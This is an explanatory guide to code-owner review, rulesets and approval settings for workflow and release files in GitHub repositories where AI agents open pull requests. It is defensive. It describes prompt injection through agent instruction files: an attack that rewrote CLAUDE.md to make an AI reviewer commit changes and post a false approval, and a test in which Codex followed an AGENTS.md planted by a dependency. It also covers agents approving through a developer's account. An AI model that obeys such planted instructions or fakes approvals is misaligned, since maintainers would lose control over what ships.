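# Code-owner review of workflow and release files in repositories where AI agents contribute code

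## What workflow files, release files and code owners are

In code-owner review, a project names a person or team as responsible for certain files, and the hosting platform blocks any change to those files until they approve it. Projects use it for many kinds of file, including those that automate testing, building and publishing. A bad edit to that automation can affect every user of the software, even if the program's own code stays the same.

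AI agents have made code-owner review more urgent. An agent is an AI system that edits code and opens pull requests with little or no step-by-step direction. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other people can review before it becomes part of the project. On GitHub, the largest host of source code, agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. These figures include pull requests of every kind, only some of which change workflow or release files.

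### From an agent's edit to a published package

For example, a small JavaScript library that reads dates might be kept in a GitHub repository, which stores its files and the history of every change to them. A user reports that the library misreads 29 February, and a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) assigns the report to an agent, such as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. The agent works on a branch, a parallel version of the files that it can edit without changing the main version. It corrects one line, saves the correction as a commit and opens a pull request.

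GitHub limits what this agent can do. It can write only to its own branch or, when someone calls it in on an existing pull request, to that pull request's branch. The pull requests it creates start as drafts, and it cannot mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them, so a person has to. By default, GitHub also holds back automated runs on the agent's code until someone with write access (the right to change the repository's contents) allows them, but a project can turn this off. These limits apply only to this product. An agent that works through a developer's own account has whatever rights the account has.

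A reviewer compares the old and new files, decides the leap-year fix is correct and approves it. Someone then merges the pull request, which adds the change to the main branch. In many projects the main branch is a protected branch, which accepts only changes that meet set conditions, such as an approval or a passing test. A ruleset is GitHub's newer way of setting such conditions for one or more repositories, and accounts on its bypass list may skip them.

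Users still have the old library. A few days later the maintainer publishes a release on GitHub, marking the current files as version 2.4.1, which starts a workflow. GitHub defines a workflow as an automated process that runs one or more jobs. A workflow file is a text file in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory that sets which commands GitHub will run, on which event and with which permissions. The commands run on a runner, which for most projects is a new virtual machine that GitHub creates for each run. Without any further human action, the runner fetches the merged files, prepares the package and uploads it to npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. Anyone who updates the library after that gets the fix.

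### A ten-line release workflow

The date library's workflow file, `release.yml`, can be very short. The version below condenses an example from GitHub's guide to publishing packages for Node.js, the usual environment for running JavaScript outside a browser.

```yaml
on: {release: {types: [published]}}
permissions: {contents: read}
jobs:
  publish:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
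      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm publish
        env: {NODE_AUTH_TOKEN: "${{ secrets.NPM_TOKEN }}"}
```

The first line is the trigger, which starts the workflow whenever someone publishes a release. The second sets permissions for the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which GitHub creates at the start of every job. The token works only within the repository and expires when the job finishes, and `contents: read` lets the job read the repository's files but not change them. The next four lines define a single job called `publish`, assign it to an Ubuntu Linux runner and open the list of steps.

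The first step uses an action, a reusable workflow step that often lives in someone else's repository. `actions/checkout` comes from GitHub and copies the project's files onto the runner. The `@v6` after its name is a label that the action's maintainers can move to newer code. Pinning means replacing the label with the fixed identifier of one version, so the action's code changes only when someone edits the workflow file. The next step, `npm ci`, installs the packages the library depends on. Then `npm publish` uploads the finished package.

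The last line supplies `NPM_TOKEN`, a secret, which is a stored credential that a workflow can use. The token proves to the registry that the upload comes from an account with the right to publish. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. This line therefore lets the run publish, and a similar line could give it any other credential the repository holds.

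Other files besides `release.yml` also affect the release. `package.json` sets the package's name and version and, since npm 12, lists the dependencies whose install scripts may run. `.npmrc` can set the registry to which `npm publish` sends the package, and in this example it also makes npm read its credential from `NODE_AUTH_TOKEN` (GitHub's longer version of the example generates `.npmrc` with an extra action). These are all release files, meaning any file that determines what a project builds, signs, versions or publishes as a release.

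The stored token will be the first part of the example to go out of date. Unattended uploads with a stored token usually rely on a kind that skips two-factor authentication. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes a plan to stop such tokens from publishing directly around January 2027. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes one replacement, in which the workflow submits a new version and a maintainer then releases it with a second factor. The other is trusted publishing, which needs no stored token. A maintainer registers one repository and one workflow file with npm. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. Switching to trusted publishing would mean removing the last line of `release.yml` and adding `id-token: write` to its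 permissions.

Trusted publishing removes a credential that someone could steal, but it makes the workflow file the proof of authority. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in how npm checked the registered repository. npm checked only the repository's name, so anyone who claimed a name that a maintainer had abandoned, and put a workflow file with the right filename there, could publish the maintainer's package. GitHub has since shipped fixes.

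### Why a workflow file differs from ordinary code

The leap-year fix runs when someone's program calls the library, but a line in a workflow file runs automatically when an event occurs, on a machine that may hold the project's credentials.

Suppose someone adds a step to `release.yml`, just before `npm publish`, that appends a few lines to the library's main file. The runner edits only its own temporary copy, so the library's source in the repository stays as the reviewers approved it, and the tests still pass. Every user who installs the next version gets the added lines, but a developer who suspected the package would not find them by reading the library's source.

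Smaller edits can matter as much. Changing `contents: read` to `contents: write` lets the job alter the repository. Replacing one action with another brings in a stranger's code, and GitHub warns that a single compromised action can expose a repository's secrets and may be able to write to the repository through the job's token. A workflow can also be dangerous without containing malicious code. If a command includes a pull request's title directly in its text, an outsider can write a title that the runner executes as another command. This flaw is called script injection, and the usual fix is to pass the title to the command as a variable.

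In its security roadmap for Actions, the service that runs workflows, GitHub (2026) described a year of incidents in which attackers targeted the automation itself as well as the software it builds. GitHub named `tj-actions/changed-files`, Nx and `trivy-action` as affected projects.

A script in a `tools` folder may need the same care as `release.yml` if a workflow runs it, because the script executes on the workflow's runner and can use whatever the step makes available to it. A project has to work out which of its files need this care, since the directory structure doesn't fully show it.

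### Code owners: the request and the block

A code owner is a person or team named as responsible for the files that match a given path pattern. On GitHub these assignments live in a file called CODEOWNERS, one rule to a line. The date library might have this one:

```
/.github/workflows/ @example-org/release-team
```

It makes the release team the owner of every file in the workflow directory. It does not cover `package.json` or `.npmrc`.

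GitHub introduced code owners in 2017, based on the OWNERS files of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. GitLab and other platforms added comparable features later. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* announced two functions, which people have since tended to treat as one. The first automatically requests a review from a file's owner when a pull request changes that file. The second prevents anyone from merging the pull request until an owner has reviewed it.

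A CODEOWNERS file on its own only requests reviews from the owners. To block merging until an owner approves, someone with administrative rights has to enable a separate option in the branch's merge settings, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. Without that option, the release team gets a notification about an edit to `release.yml`, but a colleague with write access can merge the edit before anyone on the team has opened it. The notification can also come late. GitHub does not automatically request owners' reviews on draft pull requests, so when Copilot opens a draft that changes files in the workflow directory, the release team gets the request only after a person marks the draft as ready.

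GitHub's security guide for Actions recommends adding the workflow directory to the code owners list so that changes "will first require approval from a designated reviewer", but that passage does not mention the merge setting that makes approval mandatory. If a maintainer followed only that advice, GitHub would request a code owner's review but would not block merging without it.

*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found a CODEOWNERS file in 675 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these files, 645 were valid. Only 14 had a rule written exactly as `/.github/workflows/`, and 48 had one for the whole `/.github/` directory. Those counts understate the protection, because 410 files had a catch-all rule that covers everything in the repository, including workflow files, unless a later rule overrides it. In a sample of 222 active projects, the designated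 owners took part in only a moderate share of the pull requests that touched their files, so a review request alone is weak evidence that an owner looked at the change. The data end in October 2024, when agents were opening pull requests at a much lower rate than they do now.

### The two conditions

Even with the block switched on, code-owner review prevents harm only if a harmful change reaches the owner before it takes effect and the owner recognises it as harmful. The first condition depends mostly on configuration, which a maintainer can inspect and test. No setting can guarantee the second, because it depends on what the owner notices while reading an unfamiliar file, perhaps after reviewing many others that day.

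Suppose the agent that fixed the leap-year bug had also added the step that appends code before `npm publish` in the same pull request. With the rule and the block in place, the pull request could not merge until someone on the release team approved it. The outcome would then depend on whether that reviewer asked why a release needs to modify the library's main file. If the reviewer mistook the step for routine build work and approved it, the altered package would still be published, even though the control had worked as designed.

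Suppose the agent had instead put the same commands into a script that the workflow already runs from the `tools` folder. The release team's rule does not match that folder, so the team would receive no review request. It would also receive none if someone took over the account behind an action and moved its `v6` label to malicious code. The next release would run that code, but there would be no pull request to review because nothing in the date library's repository would have changed.

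## Choosing the files and writing the ownership patterns

The date library's single CODEOWNERS rule covers the workflow directory, but a release also depends on files outside that directory. To find them, a maintainer can start with the workflow that publishes the release, follow its references to other files in the repository, and repeat this for each file found.

### Tracing the release workflow

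Suppose the library now needs a build step, which turns its source into the single file that users install. A maintainer has added this entry to `package.json`:

```json
"scripts": {"prepublishOnly": "node tools/release/build.js"}
```

npm runs a `prepublishOnly` command automatically at the start of `npm publish`. The ten lines of `release.yml` are the same as before, and nobody could learn from them that the build script exists.

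The workflow has three steps to trace. `actions/checkout@v6` refers to code in GitHub's own repository, so it adds no file to the list. A step that read `uses: ./.github/actions/setup` would refer to a local action, which the project keeps in its own repository, so the list would need that folder and every script the action calls. Trail of Bits, a security firm, similarly advises auditors to follow references from a workflow into the actions and other workflows it calls, because those may run an AI agent that does not appear in the first file.

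`npm ci` reads `package.json`, `.npmrc` and the lockfile, `package-lock.json`. The lockfile records the exact version, download address and checksum of every dependency, so someone who changes an entry can make the runner download a different package without changing `package.json`. `npm ci` also runs any install commands that `package.json` defines for the project itself. The workflow passes the publishing token only to the last step, so those commands can't read it from their environment, but they can change files on the runner that the last step packages.

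`npm publish` runs the build script while the token is available, so an edit to `tools/release/build.js` could copy the token as well as alter the shipped code. Other languages have the same weakness. In JFrog's *pull_request_target Exploitation*, researchers changed a Rust project's `build.rs`, and the workflow's `cargo build` ran it with the project's publishing token in the environment.

The build script calls a bundler, a tool that combines source files. The bundler loads `rollup.config.js` and executes whatever JavaScript it contains. Many development tools can run code from a repository in ways users don't expect. BoostSecurity's *Living Off the Pipeline (LOTP)* is a public inventory of such tools, where a maintainer can look up each tool a workflow calls.

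Any other workflow that holds a secret or can write to the repository needs the same trace. If the library also ships a container image, a workflow builds it from a `Dockerfile`, which sets the base image and the commands that run during the build. If a tool such as semantic-release chooses the version numbers, its configuration file belongs on the list too. For the date library, the result might look like this:

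| File | How the project uses it | What a bad edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| `.github/workflows/release.yml` | GitHub runs it when someone publishes a release | Add commands or widen permissions |
| `.github/actions/setup/` | Another workflow runs it as a local action | Run commands in that workflow |
| `package.json` | npm reads it and runs its scripts | Start a new command beside the token |
| `package-lock.json` | `npm ci` installs what it lists | Replace a dependency |
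| `.npmrc` | npm takes its settings from it | Send the package to another registry |
| `tools/release/build.js` | `prepublishOnly` runs it | Alter the package or copy the token |
| `rollup.config.js` | The bundler executes it | Alter the package or copy the token |
| `Dockerfile` | A workflow builds the image from it | Put other software in the image |
| `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` | Agents read them before working | Steer later edits |
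| `.github/CODEOWNERS` | GitHub picks the owners from it | Remove the release team |

Published inventories are a useful check on a list like this. Elastic, a search and security company, sorts the files its pipeline-abuse detector watches into tiers. Workflow definitions, pipeline configurations and makefiles come first, followed by Dockerfiles, package manifests, lockfiles, and signing or deployment scripts. GitHub's Agentic Workflows tool, which runs AI agents inside GitHub's automation, by default stops them from changing a longer list of files. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists manifests and lockfiles for about a dozen language toolchains, agent instruction files, CODEOWNERS, and every top-level directory whose name starts with a dot, including `.github`. Two of those directories, `.githooks` and `.husky`, hold scripts that git runs on developers' machines. GitHub's list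 omits `.npmrc`, `Dockerfile` and `build.rs`, and no general list could include a project's own build scripts, so GitHub's list can't replace the trace.

Once the release team owns every file in the chain, a contributor who wants the release to run a new script has to edit an owned file to call it. The exception is a file that a tool finds by its name alone. For example, npm checks `.npmignore` for files to leave out of a package, and an agent could add that file without changing any other file. CODEOWNERS patterns can name files that don't exist yet, so the maintainer can write the rule in advance.

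### What a rule for the workflow directory misses

The pattern `/.github/workflows/` matches only `release.yml` among the files in the table. A maintainer who copies the example in GitHub's security guide will also leave the other files uncovered.

A rule for the workflow directory covers only direct poisoning, one of two kinds of attack that MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes. In direct poisoning, the attacker edits the file that configures the automation. In indirect poisoning, the attacker edits something that file refers to, such as a makefile, script, unit test or linter (a tool that checks code style).

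*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an automated account that attacked seven public repositories in February and March 2026. In four of the seven attacks, the malicious text was in a file outside the workflow directory: a Go script in `.github/scripts`, a local action in `.github/actions`, `version.sh` and `CLAUDE.md`. Code ownership would not have stopped these attacks, because the workflows used the attacker's files before anyone reviewed them. The attacks are still good evidence of where projects keep files that their automation relies on. A rule for the whole `/.github/` directory would match the first two files but not `version.sh` or `CLAUDE.md`.

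### Agent instruction files

An agent instruction file contains directions that a coding agent reads before it starts work, such as how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Several tools share the `AGENTS.md` format, while `CLAUDE.md`, `.github/copilot-instructions.md` and `.cursorrules` each belong to one product.

Agent instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` usually have no part in publishing a package, but they can influence every later pull request that an agent writes. Suppose someone adds the line "when you fix a bug, also move all actions to their newest version" to `AGENTS.md`. Agents that follow it will then edit `release.yml` while fixing unrelated bugs. The release team would see each of those edits, but it would have seen the instruction behind them only if it also owned `AGENTS.md`. In one attack that Sharma described, the attacker rewrote a project's `CLAUDE.md`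 to make an AI reviewer commit changes and post a false approval. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude, refused and recommended adding `CLAUDE.md` to CODEOWNERS with mandatory maintainer review.

A project should check for every format of agent instruction file, since many projects have more than one. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from agents. In the more popular half, 66.2% had an instruction file, and 42.2% of those had two or more formats. The most common pair was `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. Instruction files are rarer among popular repositories in general. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 such repositories that found instruction files in 26.3%.

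If only one instruction-file format has an owner, the others can come to differ from it. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history application, `AGENTS.md` specifies one tool for checking JavaScript formatting and `CLAUDE.md` specifies another. That difference is harmless, but a similar one could mean that only some agents have a rule against editing release files.

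The pattern also has to match files at the right depth. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that OpenAI's Codex agent accepts and trusts an `AGENTS.md` file anywhere in its working environment. In CODEOWNERS, `/AGENTS.md` matches only the copy in the top directory, while `AGENTS.md` also matches copies in subdirectories. No pattern can trigger review of a copy that never enters the repository. In NVIDIA's test, a malicious dependency wrote its own `AGENTS.md` during the build, and Codex followed it. Git was not tracking that file, so no pull request would have included it.

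The number of extra review requests will vary between projects. Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files and found that they change like configuration code, through frequent small additions. But Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of the files whose history they analysed had only one recorded modification. Maintainers can check this for their own project by counting the past changes to each file with `git log`.

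### Narrow or broad ownership

The easiest way to leave no gaps is one line, `* @example-org/release-team`, which makes the release team the owner of every file. The team would then be asked to review every pull request, including the leap-year fix and each documentation correction. The few changes to `release.yml` would be mixed in with the rest, and reviewers would have less time for each one.

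Agents make this worse because one instruction can produce a very wide change. The July 2026 tianpan.co blog post *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet* describes an agent that replaces an outdated logging call across 400 directories, triggering review requests to forty teams. The example is hypothetical, but GitHub would send those requests because it requests a review for every owned path that a pull request touches.

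A reasonable compromise is for the release team to own the files that control what runs where a credential is available or what goes into the package, and for the usual reviewers to keep ordinary source code. Tests are a hard case because MITRE includes them among the files that attackers poison, but almost every bug fix changes one, so owning them all would again create too many review requests. It is usually better to run tests in a separate job from the one that publishes. GitHub warns that jobs can still affect one another, for instance when one writes files to a shared directory that a later one processes. A maintainer who leaves the tests unowned should therefore check that the publishing job uses nothing the test job produced.

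`package.json` and the lockfile are harder to assign because they change for many harmless reasons. CODEOWNERS matches only whole files, so no rule can cover the `scripts` entry and exempt the list of dependencies. A small library with a few dependency updates a month can have the release team own both files. An application that updates its dependencies every day might give the team only `package.json` and use an automated check for the lockfile, whose long lists of addresses and checksums are difficult to review by eye. This leaves a gap in the ownership rules, which the project should record.

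Moving files can also narrow a rule. If the release scripts are in `tools/release/` and the general utilities are elsewhere in `tools/`, the release team doesn't need to own all of `tools/`.

### How GitHub finds the owner of a file

An error in the CODEOWNERS file can remove an owner without causing any visible failure in a pull request. GitHub documents the following rules, which are easiest to follow in order.

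1. **GitHub chooses one file.** It looks for CODEOWNERS in `.github/`, then in the top directory, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. It does not combine them. If a project keeps its rules in the top directory and someone merges a new `.github/CODEOWNERS` with a single line, all the old rules stop working. Keeping the file in `.github/` avoids this, because no other location takes precedence.

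2. **It uses the version on the target branch.** An agent cannot remove the release team from CODEOWNERS and escape its review in the same pull request, because GitHub still applies the old version. After the merge, however, the new version applies to every later pull request. This is why CODEOWNERS needs an owner itself. Each branch also has its own copy, so an old `release-1.x` branch may have outdated rules or none.

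3. **It checks the size.** The file has to be under 3 MB. GitHub does not load a larger one, so no code owner gets a request. A hand-written file will never come close, but a script that generates one line for every file in a huge repository could.

4. **It skips invalid lines.** CODEOWNERS follows most of the pattern rules of `.gitignore`, the file that tells git which files to leave untracked, but not all of them. An exclamation mark doesn't create an exception, and square brackets don't define a range of characters. A maintainer who copies either from `.gitignore` loses that line, and the rest of the file continues to work. Before a change that GitHub (2022) announced, one bad line could sometimes stop the entire file from loading.

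5. **It takes the last pattern that matches.** Earlier matches have no effect, even if they are more specific. If two lines have the same pattern and different owners, only the second counts, so joint owners have to share a line.

6. **It checks the owners on that line.** A user needs write access to the repository. A team must be visible and must have write access of its own, even if every member already has it by another route. GitHub does not assign an owner who fails this check.

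Patterns are case sensitive on every system. A developer on a Mac, whose file system usually ignores case, may not notice that a rule for `dockerfile` doesn't match a file named `Dockerfile`. Another common mistake is using a single asterisk to cover a whole directory. GitHub gives the example of `docs/*`, which matches files directly inside `docs` but not in its subfolders. Likewise, `/.github/*` covers `.github/dependabot.yml` but nothing in `.github/workflows/`. Without the asterisk, `/.github/` covers the directory at every depth.

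A pattern with no owner after it is valid and means that nobody owns the matching files. Projects use this deliberately to exempt a subfolder from a broader rule, but people also do it by accident. Suppose Sam leaves the project and a colleague deletes only `@sam` from the line `/tools/release/ @sam`. The line still matches the release scripts and overrides any catch-all rule above it, so they have no owner. SSW, a software consultancy, describes the opposite mistake, in which someone writes a team name alone on a line. GitHub treats the name as a path with no owner, so the line matches no files and the team receives no requests.

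An unusable code owner can either block a merge or weaken its review, depending on why the owner is unusable. Valtman (2022), in *GitHub CODEOWNERS*, tested several cases with mandatory code-owner approval switched on. When the owner existed but had no write access, GitHub blocked the merge, even after that person had approved it. When the owner did not exist or had left the organisation, anyone with write access except the pull request's author could approve. The second result is more dangerous because work continues normally and nobody has a reason to investigate. These tests are more than four years old, so a project that depends on this behaviour should repeat them in a spare repository.

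Some of these faults are easy to detect. GitHub highlights errors when someone opens the CODEOWNERS file in a browser, and this command returns the same list:

```
gh api repos/OWNER/REPO/codeowners/errors
```

GitHub's check of the CODEOWNERS file examines the main branch by default. A client library for GitHub's API, in Debian's *repos_codeowners.go*, has a `ref` setting that selects another branch, so a maintainer can check old release branches too.

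### A catch-all line in the wrong place

The error list cannot reveal a valid rule that does the wrong thing. Suppose the date library's CODEOWNERS file has grown to four lines:

```
/.github/          @example-org/release-team
/package.json      @example-org/release-team
/tools/release/    @example-org/release-team
*                  @example-org/developers
```

Someone added the last line so that every pull request would have a reviewer. Suppose an agent opens a pull request that edits `release.yml`. The first line matches the file, but so does the last, because `*` matches everything. GitHub uses the last match, so it requests a review from the developers instead of the release team, and a developer's approval satisfies the code-owner requirement.

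The same happens with every other file, so the release team owns nothing, although three of the four lines name it. The developers even own the CODEOWNERS file. GitHub reports no errors because all four lines are valid, and each pull request still appears to have gone to a code owner.

To correct the file, a maintainer moves the general rules to the top and adds the rest of the inventory below them:

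```
# General rules
*                    @example-org/developers
*.md                 @example-org/docs-team

# Release files: keep these last
/.github/            @example-org/release-team
/tools/release/      @example-org/release-team
/rollup.config.js    @example-org/release-team
/package.json        @example-org/release-team
/package-lock.json   @example-org/release-team
/.npmrc              @example-org/release-team
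/.npmignore          @example-org/release-team
/Dockerfile          @example-org/release-team
AGENTS.md            @example-org/release-team
CLAUDE.md            @example-org/release-team
```

For `release.yml`, the last matching line is now `/.github/`, so the review request goes to the release team. That line also covers the CODEOWNERS file itself. Lulla and colleagues found a separate rule for `/.github/CODEOWNERS` in only 16 of their 645 valid CODEOWNERS files.

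Like a catch-all, a file-extension pattern can override the owners set by earlier lines. If the `*.md` line came last, the documentation team would own `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. A final `*.json` line for a front-end team would give that team ownership of `package.json` and the lockfile.

A maintainer can check for this by opening `release.yml` on GitHub and holding the pointer over the shield icon above the file. GitHub shows the owner and the number of the CODEOWNERS line that decided it. In the faulty version, it would show the developers and line 4. To check many files at once, the maintainer can open a draft pull request that changes one line in each and read the list of owners whose review GitHub will request. This is worth doing after every change to CODEOWNERS, because a new line at the bottom can change the owner of any file.

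### Workflows compiled from natural-language instructions

GitHub's Agentic Workflows tool lets people write a workflow largely in plain language. Suppose the date library uses one to draft its release notes. A maintainer writes `release-notes.md`, which has a block of settings, called the frontmatter, above the instructions to the agent. The command `gh aw compile` then generates `release-notes.lock.yml`, the file that GitHub runs. According to GitHub's *Workflow Structure*, the project should commit both files to `.github/workflows`.

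People write the source file and GitHub runs the compiled file, but each controls part of what the workflow does. GitHub's *Editing Workflows* explains that the compiled file loads the instructions from the source each time it runs, so a change to the instructions takes effect on the next run without recompiling. Changes to triggers, permissions, tools and network rules take effect only through the compiled file.

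Suppose the release team's rule were `/.github/workflows/*.yml`, which covers the compiled file but not the source. Someone could then rewrite the instructions in `release-notes.md`, for example to leave security fixes out of the notes, and the next run would follow them without the team receiving a review request. If the rule covered only the source, someone could edit the compiled file directly and give the job more permissions.

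The tool does compare the two files, but to catch a maintainer who changes the settings and forgets to recompile. When it compiles a workflow, it stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the frontmatter. At run time it calculates the hash again and opens an issue if the two hashes differ. The check misses changes to the instructions, which the hash leaves out. It presumably also misses a manual edit to the compiled file that leaves the stored hash alone, because the calculation uses only the source. GitHub's *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026) warns that the hash is not a security boundary, since anyone with write access can change both files together, and recommends mandatory code review.

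Compiled files are long, but their opening comments list the secrets and outside actions that the workflow uses. An owner can read those lines first and ask about any new entry. Someone could edit the comments by hand, so for an important workflow the owner can recompile the source and compare the result with the file in the pull request.

Two related kinds of file are outside the workflow directory. GitHub's *Compilation Process* describes `.github/aw/actions-lock.json`, which stores the exact version of each action that the compiler should use. An edit to this file can put different code into a workflow the next time someone compiles it. The second kind is any other file in the `.github` directory from which a workflow's instructions import text at run time. A rule for `/.github/` covers both kinds unless a later line overrides it.

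Imports can also come from web addresses. GitHub notes that the tool does not keep copies of web pages between runs, so whoever controls a page can change the agent's instructions without opening a pull request. An owner who finds such an address in a workflow can ask the author to copy the text into the repository, where the `/.github/` rule will cover it.

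## Requiring approval and deciding whose approval counts

With the corrected CODEOWNERS file, GitHub requests the release team's review of any change to `release.yml`, but an administrator still has to require the team's approval before merging.

### Three ways to make approval binding

The oldest way to require code-owner approval is a branch protection rule in which an administrator turns on the "Require review from Code Owners" option. Administrators are exempt by default, but a project can apply the rule to them by selecting another option that forbids bypassing.

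A ruleset can include the same requirement, and GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* calls rulesets the recommended way to protect branches. Several rulesets can apply to one branch, and only accounts on the bypass list are exempt. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, anyone who can read a repository can view its rulesets, so a contributor can check whether the requirement exists without asking an administrator.

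In both cases, one approval from any listed owner is enough. If the line for `/.github/` lists a team of twelve, the least careful member can approve a change to `release.yml` without the others. Adding people to the team makes approvals quicker to get but no stricter.

The required reviewer rule, which GitHub released in preview in November 2025 and made generally available in February 2026, can require more. An administrator picks a team, lists file patterns and sets how many of the team's members must approve, from zero to ten. Setting the number to zero adds the team to the pull request without requiring its approval. One ruleset can name up to 15 teams, each with its own patterns and number. GitHub's preview announcement gave the example of a team that must give two approvals for workflow and YAML files.

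These patterns are in the repository's settings, so a pull request cannot change them. They also don't depend on each branch's copy of CODEOWNERS. If the ruleset covers the old `release-1.x` branch, the release team has to approve changes there even if that branch's CODEOWNERS file is years out of date.

The rule also avoids the problem of the misplaced catch-all line, because each team has a separate list. An entry that covers every file for the developers should add a second requirement without removing the release team's. Order still matters within each team's list. Unlike in CODEOWNERS, an exclamation mark creates an exception, so a maintainer could list `/tools/release/*` and then `!/tools/release/README.md` to exempt the README.

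| | Code-owner option in a branch protection rule | Code-owner option in a ruleset | Required reviewer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the file patterns | CODEOWNERS on the target branch | CODEOWNERS on the target branch | The ruleset |
| Possible approvers | Users and teams | Users and teams | Teams only |
| Approvals needed | One, from any owner | One, from any owner | Zero to ten from each team |
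| A file that matches two entries | The last entry counts | The last entry counts | Each team's requirement applies |
| Repositories under a personal account | Available | Available | Not available |

GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* presents the rule as an addition to CODEOWNERS, which remains the way to name individual people and request optional reviews. A project that uses both has to keep two lists consistent, but this is little work for a dozen release files, and a mistake in one list no longer removes the protection.

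GitLab has similar controls in its paid tiers. A maintainer turns on code-owner approval for a protected branch and can divide the CODEOWNERS file into sections, each with its own owners and number of approvals. GitLab applies the sections separately, so a catch-all pattern in one does not override another. Other settings stop people from approving a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) that they opened or added commits to. Another setting removes existing approvals when someone adds a commit.

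### Keeping an approval tied to what the owner read

Suppose Maria, a member of the release team, approves an agent's pull request after reading it. The agent then pushes another commit that changes `contents: read` to `contents: write`. Unless an administrator has chosen otherwise, Maria's approval still stands, and a colleague can merge the change without her having seen it.

GitHub's setting to dismiss stale approvals prevents this. When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records its changes at that moment. If the changes later differ, GitHub withdraws the approval, and someone has to approve again. A new commit has this effect, and clicking "Update branch" or merging a related pull request into the target branch can too. Owners will sometimes have to reapprove a change they have already read. The setting covers every pull request to the branch, including the many that touch no release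 file, so people on a busy project may ask to turn it off.

A second setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. GitHub offers this as a compromise for complicated pull requests with many reviewers, because it leaves older approvals in place. On its own, it is a poor substitute for dismissing stale approvals. A developer outside the release team could meet the requirement by approving the agent's late commit, and Maria's earlier approval would presumably still count as the code owner's. GitHub advises dismissing stale approvals for projects worried about people adding unapproved content to approved pull requests.

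The latest-push setting is still worth having alongside dismissal, especially for pull requests that agents open. Suppose Maria corrects a mistake in an agent's edit to `release.yml` by pushing a commit to the agent's branch. Maria is not the author of the pull request, so without the setting GitHub would accept Maria's approval of that commit. With the setting on, another person has to approve it. The setting also stops people from adding their own code to an agent's pull request and approving it themselves.

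With either setting on, GitHub rejects a manually created merge commit pushed to the branch unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub generates. A release script that pushes a non-matching merge commit will stop working and need to merge through GitHub.

### Removing reviews and bypassing the rules

An owner who chooses "Request changes" blocks the merge until that owner approves. Because the owner may be away, GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss the review. So if Maria objects to a new step in `release.yml` and another owner approves the pull request, a developer can dismiss Maria's review and merge. An agent working through a developer's account could do the same. A ruleset can limit dismissal to chosen users, teams and apps. The release team is the natural choice for release files, since its members can tell whether someone has answered the objection.

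The bypass list needs more caution than any other setting because it can exempt its members from all the others. It can contain roles, teams, apps and individual users, including service accounts (accounts used by software). Projects often add a release bot so that it can commit the new version number directly to the main branch. Anyone who can run commands with the bot's credential can then edit `release.yml` on that branch without review. Having the bot open a pull request for the version number is safer, although a person then has to approve it.

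Some projects want an exemption for emergencies, such as a broken release while the owners are asleep. GitHub can restrict an exemption to pull requests, so anyone using it must open one, leaving a visible record, before merging without approval. In its guidance on governing agents, GitHub advises large organisations to monitor agents' attempts to bypass rulesets and to apply the usual checks to agents' changes without exemption.

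### An agent's account and the person behind it

GitHub does not let a pull request's author supply its required approval. When an agent writes the change on someone's instructions, who counts as the author depends on which account the agent uses.

Many developers run an agent on their own computer with their own GitHub credentials. If Jonas does this, GitHub treats the agent's pull requests as his, so somebody else has to approve them. But the agent can also review other people's pull requests as Jonas. If he is on the release team, the agent could approve another agent's change to `release.yml`, and GitHub would record it as a code owner's approval. A narrower access token doesn't solve this, because GitHub uses the same permission for opening and reviewing pull requests.

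A project can instead create a separate bot account for the agent and keep it off the release team. The bot's approval then cannot satisfy the code-owner requirement, and everyone can see which pull requests an agent opened. But the bot is now the author, so the person who gave it the task can approve the result. For example, Maria would need a colleague's approval if she edited `release.yml` herself, but she could tell the bot to make the same edit and then approve it alone.

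Whether that is acceptable depends on which danger the project wants to guard against. Maria's review can catch an agent's mistakes, because she did not write the code and may notice that it does something odd. It does not protect against a dishonest maintainer or a thief with Maria's password, because the same account starts the change and approves it.

GitHub takes the stricter view for its own agent. *Review output from Copilot* warns that if someone asks Copilot for a pull request, their own approval won't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. Copilot is the author of its commits, and GitHub lists the person who requested the work as co-author. GitHub applies the same principle to automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or after an event. It attributes their pull requests to whoever created the automation, and that person cannot approve them.

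GitHub's rule refers to the required number of approvals and does not mention code owners. Suppose Maria, a member of the release team, asks Copilot to edit `release.yml` and approves the result, and a developer outside the team also approves it. The developer's approval meets the required number. If Maria's approval still satisfies the code-owner requirement, the change can merge without anyone else on the release team seeing it. Requiring two approvals from the release team prevents this, because at least one must come from a member who did not ask for the change.

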